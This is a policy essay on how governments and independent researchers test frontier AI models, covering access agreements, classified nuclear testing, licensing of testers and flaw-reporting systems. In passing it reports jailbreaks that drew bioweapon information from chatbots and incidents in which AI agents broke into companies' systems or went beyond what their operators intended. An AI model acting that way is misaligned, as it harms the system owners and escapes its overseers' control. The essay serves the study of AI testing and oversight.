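Government testers can examine models that developers have not yet released, sometimes with the usual safeguards removed. They can also check a model's answers against secret information that most private testers may not lawfully see. But in Britain and the United States, government testers get access only if developers agree. Unlike the European Commission, neither country's testing body can demand access under threat of a fine.

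### How the two institutes get models

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, relies on companies' cooperation. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that by April 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models, assessing their safeguards and suggesting improvements. In May, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Commons that the institute had worked with every frontier company before the release of its models, including with Anthropic on Mythos.

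The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. It signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the new agreements provide for pre-release evaluations and other research.

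Developers may also give CAISI model versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements*. Testing these versions reveals abilities that safeguards would hide. A few private evaluators, such as METR, also get early access by arrangement with a developer, but governments can more easily get it from several competing companies at once.

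If a developer refuses, the institutes can do little except complain or wait. Once the model is on sale they can test it as any customer could, but only with its safeguards on and too late to influence the release. According to Computer Weekly, a committee of British MPs raised concerns in 2024 about reports that developers had not given the UK institute early access to some models, despite agreeing to at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

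Models that anyone can download are an exception, because testers don't need the developer to give them access. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of several such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### Who may publish the results

No statute in either country gives the public a right to see the institutes' findings. What the institutes publish depends on their agreements with developers and on what the government wants to release.

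Government testers have published results under voluntary agreements before. In late 2024, the British and American bodies jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published a report on each. The British institute still publishes a good deal. In September 2026, Narayan cited its finding that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (*Artificial intelligence update* (2026)).

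The American centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Developers sometimes describe government tests in their own safety reports, but they decide how much to include.

### Why nuclear testing needs the state

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the US government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it can be restricted from the moment it exists, even in a physicist's private calculation or perhaps a chatbot's answer.

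In 1979 the government obtained a court order that stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The author had used public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

A careful tester is unlikely to go to prison under this law. The main offence of passing on restricted data requires intent to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or at least reason to believe the data will be used that way. But the *Progressive* case suggests that a tester who planned to publish a model's answers could face a court order, even if they had never seen a government secret.

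The more practical difficulty is that a private tester who asks a model how to design a warhead may not be able to tell a correct answer from a convincing mistake. Someone with the right security clearance could, but could not simply report the results to the developer, because confirming which parts were right might reveal restricted data.

### Anthropic and the nuclear agency

Anthropic's partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, is one way around this. The partnership began in April 2024, and Anthropic described it publicly in August 2025.

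The NNSA tested Claude models in a secure environment over about a year. Because the agency's own experts did the testing, Anthropic's engineers did not need to learn any weapons secrets. The NNSA then drew up a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about topics such as nuclear medicine or energy policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it.

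Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that screens conversations with Claude. In early tests on a few hundred artificial prompts, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the questions about nuclear weapons and none of the harmless ones.

Both sides relied on delegated permission. Anthropic let the agency choose who would attack its model, and the agency, which controls access to the restricted data, decided how much Anthropic could learn from the results.

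Outsiders have to take parts of this arrangement on trust. They can read the classifier's score, but not the agency's findings about what Claude knew. They also cannot check whether the list covers the right warning signs, since publishing it would help people avoid them. Artificial prompts may also be easier to sort than questions from someone trying to hide their purpose.

### Biology and hacking

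The case for reserving testing to the state is weaker in biology and hacking. Ordinary US classification rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A virologist who independently works out a dangerous technique does not break those rules by knowing it. Private organisations already test models on difficult virology questions without access to secrets.

Governments can draw on knowledge that private testers lack. They may have records of old weapons programmes, including which steps caused the most trouble, and intelligence about what terrorists have tried. Their hackers may know of software flaws that nobody has made public. A test based on this knowledge could show whether a model helps with the parts of an attack that are hardest in practice, which a test based on textbooks might miss.

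But much government testing does not need secrets. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the British institute found two OpenAI tools had completed its hardest hacking test in five hours. A private laboratory with enough money and access could run a comparable test. The case for government testing is therefore strongest for nuclear weapons and weakens as more of the necessary knowledge becomes public.

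State testers may still need legal permission of their own, such as ministerial authorisation under section 111 for tests of image generators in Britain.

### Washington widens its testing

In June 2026, the Trump administration announced plans to test more advanced models before their wider release. It directed several federal agencies to work with leading developers on cybersecurity and national security evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). The president's order asks, but does not compel, companies to give the government previews of powerful new models, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

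The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised a voluntary framework for these tests. It did not release the document, the measures it would use or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework concerns models' hacking abilities and came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that the government still had not published it.

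It makes sense to keep individual test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to answer them. There is less reason to keep the public from knowing which companies take part, what kinds of risk the tests cover and what happens after a bad result. Tucker (2026) points out in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the testing process could influence how companies develop advanced AI even while many of its details remain confidential.

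### The dispute over British access

On 25 September 2026, news organisations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute. According to a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason for an American review to come first: "because they're American companies".

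The security argument could justify a short delay. If a new model can find flaws in American power stations or banks, it makes sense to fix them before more people get access. The nationality argument has no such limit and could make Britain one of the last countries to get access to every model.

On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. In December, British officials were still worried about losing early access, which suggests that the institute had it again by then.

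The dispute shows that the institute depends on the American government as well as on the developers. A company may be willing to share a model but have little reason to annoy its own government for a foreign tester. The US government had already shown that it was prepared to restrict access to products on sale when it barred foreign users from two of Anthropic's models in June.

### Should independent testing be compulsory?

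In Britain, the main case for compulsion comes from *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs. The committee published it on 18 November, a few weeks after the dispute. It praises the institute's work but notes that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the company's.

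The committee lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any legal power to get access to models, any independent checks on companies' safety claims, or any power to restrict or stop a model's use. If the government could inspect a model but not stop its release, it might find a danger and have to watch the company go ahead anyway.

Shortly before the business secretary's interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, also called for testing before release to become the norm, Constantin reports. A norm could be voluntary, so this is not quite a call for a new law.

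Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave his warning about losing access to foreign models in a BBC interview on 6 December. He said that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that much of the race was between the United States and China. He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

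This is partly right, since most of the leading developers are outside Britain, as the committee acknowledges. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer could then delay the launch there or skip it. British businesses would lose a useful product, and the institute might lose the chance to study it. The law would also do little about a model that a foreign company used only internally, or one that people had already downloaded.

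Constantin, citing *The Guardian*, reports that officials have a more specific fear that the institute could lose its early access to American tools if there is a new regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that the AI Security Institute should be independent of the government but should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its position as a trusted technical body. Companies may well share more with a scientific adviser than with a regulator that can fine them.

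But the September dispute weakens Reynolds's argument. Britain nearly lost early access to American models even though it had passed no testing law. Avoiding legislation may make such a loss less likely, but it does not prevent one. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The European Union has done so for a much larger market, and several American developers have signed its Code of Practice. This gives Byrne some support, but the Commission's power to impose fines is too new for anyone to know how companies will react to a serious demand.

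The government used to be keener on legislation. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says that, after an earlier parliamentary inquiry, the government agreed that AI needed its own law, promised to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models and said it would give the institute a statutory basis. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (October 2026), Narayan said that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary". Reynolds's interview suggests that ministers do not think compulsory testing is necessary yet.

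In a speech, Narayan compared the AI Security Institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. That is a good argument for hiring experts before writing rules. But the inspectors of 1833 also had a legal right to enter the factories, and the institute has no equivalent right.

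A narrower law might avoid some of Reynolds's concerns. It could let the government demand access to a model only after its release in Britain, or only after a serious incident, while early testing stayed voluntary. This would give the institute a legal power to use when a developer refused access, but it would not stop a dangerous launch.

### The weaknesses of government testing

A government that tests models in secret asks the public to trust its findings. If CAISI finds that a model can help attack a power grid, and the developer releases the model anyway, outsiders may never learn about the concern. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept high-stakes AI outputs purely out of faith in institutions, without evidence they can verify. The same standard should apply to the government's conclusions about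 a model.

Political control is a related danger. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the American centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. A White House that wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones may prefer not to hear that a new American model is unsafe, and might be quicker to publicise bad results for a foreign model or for a company it dislikes. The report does not show that anyone changed a result, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if someone had, because the centre no longer publishes its research.

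Both bodies are also small. Narayan says the British institute has just over a hundred technical experts, who have to cover everything from biology to agents that escape their instructions. ABC News calls the American centre "tiny" and says it has no permanent leader, although it had a newly appointed director, Chris Fall, as recently as May. Bodies this small have to choose which models and dangers to examine, and a clean result in one area does not show that a model is safe in the others.

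Government testers can make mistakes with dangerous models, too. Narayan's September statement listed the AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that had reported incidents in which an AI agent went beyond what its operators intended. The institute deserves credit for reporting its own incident. But official status does not make a risky experiment safe, and a law that gave the state more powerful models to test would also need to set rules for how the state must contain them.

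The usual reply to these criticisms is that only the state can lawfully hold some of the relevant knowledge. This is nearly true for nuclear weapons, and greater openness by AI companies would not change it. But the knowledge can be held by anyone the state has cleared for it, including people who do not work for the government. Private contractors run most of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, and their staff handle restricted data every day.

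A government could therefore clear a few people from independent organisations to test models on nuclear subjects or to review the official tests. They could not publish the details, but they could tell the public whether the work was competent and whether the developer had dealt with the findings. Because the government would decide whom to clear and could withdraw the clearance, they would be less independent than an outside evaluator of, for example, a model's racial bias. They would still be harder to silence than officials who report to the White House.

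## How should the limits of an exemption be drawn?

An exemption for testers can be conduct-based or approval-based. A conduct-based exemption protects anyone who follows published rules, and somebody checks afterwards whether they did. An approval-based exemption protects only people or organisations that an authority approved before they started testing. Belgium's law on vulnerability research and HackerOne's standard text are conduct-based, while Britain's section 111 and the AI companies' vetted access programmes are approval-based.

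### What each design is good at

Conduct-based protection is quicker because researchers don't have to wait for permission. A researcher who notices on a Friday evening that a new chatbot gives dangerous advice can test it that weekend. It is also better for independence, because nobody chooses the testers, so a ministry or company cannot exclude a researcher it dislikes by ignoring their application. Much of that independence is lost if the company alone decides afterwards who acted in good faith, as Longpre and colleagues warned.

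Approval gives testers more certainty before they start. A university's lawyers can read a document that names the tester, the model and the dates, whereas a tester relying on general rules has to guess how a judge will interpret a phrase like "reasonable care". Precise rules, such as Belgium's 24-hour deadline for a first report, help, but their drafters cannot foresee every test.

Approval also keeps out some of the people who would abuse the exemption. Under a conduct-based rule, the authorities can only punish them later, if they can find them. That may be enough when the worst outcome is a chatbot telling offensive jokes, but not when it is an image of child abuse or instructions for growing a dangerous virus, because nobody can take back copies that have already spread.

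A country does not have to choose one design for everything. British drug law uses both.

### Drug licences in Britain

Britain divides controlled drugs into five schedules. Universities and hospitals can study drugs in Schedules 2 to 5 without a domestic licence from the Home Office. Schedule 1 covers drugs with no approved medical use, such as LSD and psilocybin, and anyone who studies them needs a licence. A university chemist who follows the storage rules may therefore be free to work on one drug but need advance approval to study another in the same laboratory.

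The Home Office's *Controlled drugs domestic licences* says officials may visit the premises, but only once everyone named in the application has a valid criminal-record check. The department's *Guidelines for standard operating procedures* says a licensee's written procedures should cover audits, the destruction of drugs, staff vetting, access records, and thefts and losses. Its *Annual statistical returns guidance notes* explains that licensees also send in yearly statistics, even if they have nothing to report.

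The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), which advises ministers, asked researchers about barriers to their work. In its *Consideration of barriers to research part 2* (2023), academics reported that getting a licence took around a year, although many research grants last only three years. A new licence to possess controlled drugs costs £3,133, according to the Home Office's *Controlled drugs and precursor chemicals*, and each licence covers only one site. One respondent to the ACMD thought that only the best-funded projects on the most urgent questions could go ahead.

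Fewer than 20 people and organisations responded, and the ACMD had asked about barriers, so their complaints may not be typical. The Home Office's stated processing time of 8 to 10 weeks is for existing licensees who need no visit and have sent in all their documents. Long waits seem to affect mainly new applicants. A similar licence for AI testing could prevent a doctoral student from doing the work while having little effect on a large developer.

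The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD) recommended letting universities and hospitals study Schedule 1 drugs under the Schedule 2 rules, while companies would still need a licence. It did not expect the change to increase the risk of drugs going missing, though it gave no figures for losses from licensed laboratories. In its *Government response to the ACMD's report on barriers to research* (2025), the UK government agreed in principle and promised a pilot if feasible, but pointed out that the change would remove the checks that come with a licence.

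The ACMD also considered exempting any "approved research organisation", including companies. It saw wide benefits but admitted that the term would be hard to define without creating loopholes, and the UK government agreed. An exemption for "AI safety researchers" would face the same difficulty.

### Pathogen licences in the United States

The American rules on dangerous pathogens grew out of a 1995 case in which Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier of laboratory cultures. He used a false letterhead to make his home look like a laboratory. The supplier's staff became suspicious when he rang to complain about the wait and described his planned experiments. Police later found the vials unopened in his car. According to *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015), no law then prohibited anyone from acquiring plague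 bacteria, and Harris eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

Laboratories now must register before holding "select agents", listed pathogens and toxins such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run the programme. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 230 organisations had registered by the end of 2024, and 8,902 people had permission to handle the agents. The FBI checks each person's records every three years. Inspectors made 196 visits in 2024. Officials keep a national database of who holds which agents, and laboratories need approval to send a sample to another laboratory.

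Registration can take years. The Federal Select Agent Program approved seven new organisations in 2024, one of which had applied in 2019, and six others were still waiting at the end of the year. Applicants may have caused some of the delay, for instance if they had not finished building a laboratory. Inspection reports take less time. In 2025 the programme issued final reports in an average of 19 business days and met its 30-day target 88% of the time.

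The rules may also have made research more expensive. Morse describes a study of papers published before and after Congress tightened the law in 2001 and 2002. For every million dollars of funding, anthrax papers fell from 17 to 3 and Ebola papers from 14 to 6. Papers on an unregulated bacterium also fell, from 26 to 17, so the rules cannot explain the whole decline. The study also did not allow for the rising cost of animal experiments. The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola grew. In a separate survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that these agents needed regulation.

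Official records show very little leakage. Laboratories reported 88 losses between 2004 and 2010, but investigators confirmed only one, a sample that a shipping company had probably destroyed by accident. Of the nine reports in 2024, one involved a missing sample that the laboratory found, and the other eight resulted from poor record-keeping. Nobody reported a theft in either period.

But laboratories can report only what they notice. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that a Defense Department laboratory accidentally sent live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years. Nobody discovered this until May 2015, so the mistake probably continued throughout the period when official reports showed a single confirmed loss.

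### What each limit is for

An exemption for AI testing needs limits, but most of them can cause problems if they are too strict or missing.

| Limit | What goes wrong without it | What goes wrong if it is too strict |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | An offender can call anything a test | A tester cannot follow up an unexpected flaw |
| Models covered | Someone approved to test one product can collect models built for abuse | Protection ends whenever the developer updates the model |
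| Permitted outputs | A tester can go on making illegal material after proving the flaw | Nobody can measure how often a safeguard fails |
| Secure premises | Dangerous outputs end up on home laptops | Only large institutions can take part |
| Retention and deletion | Testers build up archives that other people could steal | Nobody can check the finding or the repair |
| Staff checks | An offender can join an approved team | Good testers without the right papers stay out |
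| Reporting | Developers do not hear about flaws, and regulators do not hear about leaks | Paperwork crowds out testing |
| Publication | Attackers may learn a method before the developer can respond | A company can bury a finding |
| Duration | People keep their permission after they change jobs | Permission runs out halfway through a project |
| Withdrawal | Nobody can stop a careless tester | An approver can silence a critic |
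| Penalties | Testers can treat the conditions as optional | Honest testers decide not to take the risk |

The limits on purpose and models should be somewhat flexible. Select agent laboratories must describe their work in advance and seek approval for changes. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program approved 551 updates to these descriptions, more than two for every registered organisation. AI testers may change direction from one day to the next, so approving a family of models and a type of harm would be more practical than approving a single version and a fixed list of prompts.

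An exemption should limit how many illegal outputs testers produce rather than how many attempts they make. Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 1,000 attempts on average. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 37% chance of seeing no failure, and would need about 3,000 attempts to bring that down to 5%. A tester limited to 100 attempts would usually miss the flaw. A cap of three illegal images would allow a proper test and still prevent the tester from building a collection.

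The most dangerous work may need a second permission. The select agent programme requires one for certain experiments, such as making some pathogens resistant to a drug. It received two requests in 2024 and approved both, so a rule like this can create little work if it covers few experiments.

Physical security matters less for AI than for pathogens. US rules require three barriers and an intrusion alarm around the most dangerous biological agents. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a stock check that would reveal a missing vial would not reveal the theft. Keeping the computer off the internet and recording every time someone opens or copies a file would help more. After deleting the outputs, testers could keep the prompts, settings and a written description under the same security, so that someone else could repeat the test.

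The obvious weakness of staff checks is that they look at a person's past. Of the 18 people who failed the FBI's check in 2024, seven were in the country unlawfully and six had a serious conviction. The other cases involved drug use, mental health and a pending criminal charge. None of these categories shows that someone planned an attack, and a person planning one might have a clean record. The spores in the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 presumably came from a federal laboratory, according to Morse. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents must therefore also keep assessing staff after hiring them and hold yearly briefings on insider threats.

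Testers also need to be able to admit mistakes. Laboratories reported 273 accidental releases of select agents in 2024, none of which made anyone ill. Regulators can learn from near misses like these, but they would probably hear about fewer if every report led to punishment. Researchers in the survey that Morse describes worried that an accidental violation could damage their careers.

Regulators should share information too. After the GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) called for more openness about incidents, the select agent programme agreed to tell laboratories about common violations, their causes and how to correct them. An AI regulator could do the same without naming the testers or publishing their methods.

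The two licensing systems also set different time limits. Select agent registrations usually last three years, which is long enough for most projects. British licences to import or export controlled drugs are valid for three months, and researchers told the ACMD that a delayed shipment could mean applying again. An AI tester waiting for a developer to fix a flaw could also have to reapply if permission expired before the retest.

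Permission may also end early, and someone must then deal with any material the tester still holds. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, a suspended laboratory must stop work but may keep its pathogens in secure storage. A similar rule would help the fictional charity Brightwater deal with its leftover images. Less serious failures call for a milder response, such as the plans that select agent laboratories can agree to for correcting problems. One laboratory began such a plan in 2024, and none was suspended or lost its registration that year.

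### When does vetting pay?

Suppose 1,000 people apply to test a model, and 10 of them are malicious. Vetting rejects nine of the 10, but it also rejects 20% of the 990 genuine testers, leaving 792. If each genuine tester has a 0.02 chance of finding a serious flaw, vetting reduces the average number who find one from 990 × 0.02 = 19.8 to 792 × 0.02 = 15.84.

Vetting therefore loses 3.96 finds and prevents nine malicious admissions. It is worthwhile if the harm from one malicious admission is greater than 0.44 times the value of one find (3.96 ÷ 9).

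These numbers are invented, and the answer depends on several assumptions. Every find is equally valuable, and no two testers find the same flaw. Vetting costs nothing, and the genuine testers it rejects find nothing by other means. The attackers it rejects cannot get a similar model elsewhere. Changing the assumptions can move the answer a long way:

| Change to the example | Cost of vetting, in finds | Harmful admissions prevented | Harm per admission needed for vetting to pay, in finds |
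|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.96 | 9 | 0.44 |
| Checking applicants costs as much as one find is worth | 4.96 | 9 | 0.55 |
| Rejected genuine testers were twice as likely as others to find a flaw | 7.92 | 9 | 0.88 |
| Half of the rejected attackers get an equally useful model elsewhere | 3.96 | 4.5 | 0.88 |
| Nine in ten of them do | 3.96 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| All of them do | 3.96 | 0 | Vetting never pays |
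| Only one applicant in 1,000 is malicious | 4.00 | 0.9 | 4.44 |

If a share *s* of the rejected attackers can find an equally good substitute, the break-even point rises to 0.44 ÷ (1 − *s*). Substitutes also weaken pathogen rules. Morse accepts that these rules make an important contribution for smallpox, which no longer circulates, but may do less for agents that a trained microbiologist could isolate from nature.

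Turning testers away matters less when their finds overlap. In the extreme case, the model has only one serious flaw, and each tester independently has a 0.02 chance of finding it. The chance that all 792 approved testers miss it is 0.98 to the power of 792, or about one in nine million, so admitting the other 198 would add almost nothing. Real testing probably falls between this case and one with no overlap, with many people finding the obvious flaws and a few finding the strange ones. Vetting does the most damage if it mainly excludes the people who find the strange ones.

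Whether a scheme should vet testers depends on what they will test. An attacker who joins a scheme for testing a public chatbot gains little beyond what an ordinary account provides, so vetting is unlikely to be worth the discoveries it would prevent. Vetting would clearly be worthwhile for a version without safeguards that could help design a biological weapon, unless attackers could get an equally capable model elsewhere, because admitting one malicious tester might do more harm than thousands of discoveries could prevent.

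Tests for CSAM are a special case because an exemption would give offenders a defence in court, which they cannot get elsewhere. This is a good reason to approve these testers in advance, even though offenders can already get image models without safeguards.

Nobody seems to know what share of applicants would be malicious. The select agent programme granted 4,210 approvals in 2024, but its 18 refusals are a poor guide to how many people wanted to cause harm.

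### Who should approve testers?

Any approver has a reason to be too strict. It may get bad press for admitting an attacker, but nobody will ever know if it rejects someone who would have found a serious flaw. An approver that cared only about avoiding blame would reject far more than 20% of genuine testers.

A developer has a further reason to turn testers away, because the findings it would miss are often embarrassing to it. But it knows its model best and can grant access quickly, so it should have a chance to explain the technical risks of a particular test. It can do this without choosing the testers, as the EU's rules on researchers' access to social media data show.

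A regulator is more independent of the developer, and Parliament or Congress can give its approvals legal force. But a government may also want to approve its own testing. In 2017, GAO found that the select agent programme was not fully independent of the laboratories it oversaw, because CDC and APHIS, which run the programme, both had laboratories of their own. The two agencies confirmed an arrangement in which CDC leads inspections of APHIS laboratories and APHIS leads inspections of CDC's. This is better than letting each inspect itself, but agencies that run a programme together may still be lenient with each other. Britain puts pathogen laboratories under a separate health and safety agency. By the same logic, a ministry whose own staff test AI models should not be the only body that approves and inspects those tests.

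Universities know their researchers and can discipline them, but some are much better equipped than others. One researcher told the ACMD that universities with less focus on research tended to push the work of drug licensing onto individual academics. Universities also want grants, including from AI companies, and have little reason to vouch for people who work elsewhere.

An accredited body could approve testers from universities, charities and small firms, and people who work alone. If applicants funded the body, it might be tempted to accept too many of them, and if developers funded it, it might avoid approving their critics. A levy on all developers, which a regulator collected and passed on, would reduce both risks. The regulator could accredit the body, check a sample of its decisions and keep responsibility for the most dangerous tests.

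The UK government has considered a similar choice for its proposed AI Growth Lab, which would let companies try out AI products under temporarily relaxed rules. RPC's *UK proposes AI Growth Lab* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the options as either one central laboratory run by the government or several led by regulators. Each participant would have a licence setting out permitted activities, reporting duties and audits, and the laboratory could stop a trial immediately. The scheme is aimed at companies with products to try out, not at outside testers. BILETA, an association of technology law academics, responded by asking for safe harbours for researchers who red team high-risk models, together with strict liability for companies.

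Whoever decides, a rejected applicant should be able to appeal. Four of the 18 people whom the select agent programme refused in 2024 appealed, and all four lost. That may be because the grounds for refusal are mostly matters of record, such as a conviction, which leave little to argue about. But deciding whether somebody is a serious AI researcher takes judgement, so someone who had no part in the first decision would need to review the evidence afresh. The appeal would also need a deadline short enough for the model still to be in use.

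The last difficulty is deciding when an approver should be liable for harm caused by a tester it approved. Few universities or accredited bodies would take the job if they were liable for everything a tester did, but an approver that was never liable could approve people carelessly. A reasonable middle course is to make approvers liable only when they skip a check they should have carried out. The supplier that sent plague bacteria to Harris had accepted his letterhead without finding out that the address was a private house. An approver that made the same mistake should be liable, but one that did its checks properly and was deceived by a skilled impostor should not.

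The tester would remain responsible for deliberate misuse. But an honest tester who relied on an approval should stay protected until someone withdraws the approval, even if the approver was wrong to grant it. Otherwise testers would have to investigate the approver before they could safely begin.

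## Does wider testing make models safer or help people misuse them?

Wider testing finds flaws that developers have missed, but it makes a model safer only if somebody fixes them before attackers can use them. A company can often quickly fix a chatbot that leaks customers' data. A weakness that many models share is much harder to fix, and a company cannot repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

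### What outsiders notice

In August 2024, organisers at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, challenged attendees to find flaws in OLMo, a downloadable language model from the Allen Institute for AI. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that most submissions concerned ways past the model's safety filter. However, the model's documentation seemed to say that OLMo could give legal advice, and one participant with a background in policy research showed that it did so readily and sometimes made things up. The developers changed the documentation to rule this use out. The warning was useful because lawyers had already submitted court papers citing cases that chatbots had invented, and a team of security specialists might not have thought of it.

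While checking the submissions, the judges also discovered that the developers were mistakenly running the safety filter on a more permissive setting than expected. Longpre and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that independent testers elsewhere had found weaknesses in languages for which models have little training data.

Testers whom the developer neither chose nor paid can also publish results the developer would rather keep private. In July 2026, researchers at the technology company Cisco reported getting information about biological weapons from major chatbots despite their safeguards. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no model resisted completely and that success rates reached 88%. By contrast, a participant in Anthropic's private bounty would have needed the company's consent to publish a jailbreak.

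Outsiders can be wrong, though. In June 2026, Anthropic disputed a researcher's claim to have got dangerous material out of its Fable 5 model. According to the security journalist Eduard Kovacs, the company said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic was judging a complaint about its own product, so readers had no neutral verdict.

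Careful methods make an outside result harder to dismiss. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. The same five AI judges reviewed every apparent success, and the researchers counted it only if at least four judges agreed.

### A system for reporting flaws

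*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by more than 30 researchers led by Longpre, proposed a way to handle outsiders' findings. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the researchers argued that companies' own teams and pre-approved contractors had failed to reveal the full range of real-world risks, partly because many flaws emerge only once millions of people are using a model. Outsiders who found a flaw could email the developer and perhaps hear nothing more, or post it on social media, but neither ensured that anyone fixed it.

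In an article reproduced in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Longpre called this "a little bit of the Wild West". Some of the group knew the problem first-hand because they had found a flaw in OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but their experience cannot show how much in-house teams miss.

The group wanted a standard report form with rules of good faith, together with the legal and technical safe harbours from the 2024 proposal. It also wanted a Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearing house that would list known flaws and what developers had done about them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains how such a centre could send reports to subscribers. Meta might subscribe to all reports about a particular Llama model, and a government agency to all reports about cybersecurity.

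In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee deliberately define "flaw" broadly, as any unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". The definition covers bias and false information as well as security holes, but it can be applied only if the developer has explained what the model is for.

A case from 2026 shows how coordination could improve the public disclosure of problems found in testing. In late July, a testing company called Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into computer systems during its tests. Irregular regarded this as one issue, but the companies disclosed it separately over about seven weeks, with Google last, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). All four companies knew early, but because their public announcements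 were not coordinated, anyone who read only the first could have thought that a single company had the problem.

A working version of the reporting system appeared in June 2026. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and only one gave guidance on CSAM. One form had seven fields and another had 53. The paper found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

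People reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first say whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves CSAM. If it involves CSAM, the system refers them to the proper authorities and does not accept the report, because even submitting the evidence could be illegal. Other users complete at least six fields and can then download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases.

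The FLARE-AI team acknowledges that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract hackers, so the system does not keep one. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but has not yet shown that the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. Automatic delivery was not fully active in the demonstration version, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

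### What contests and bounties have found

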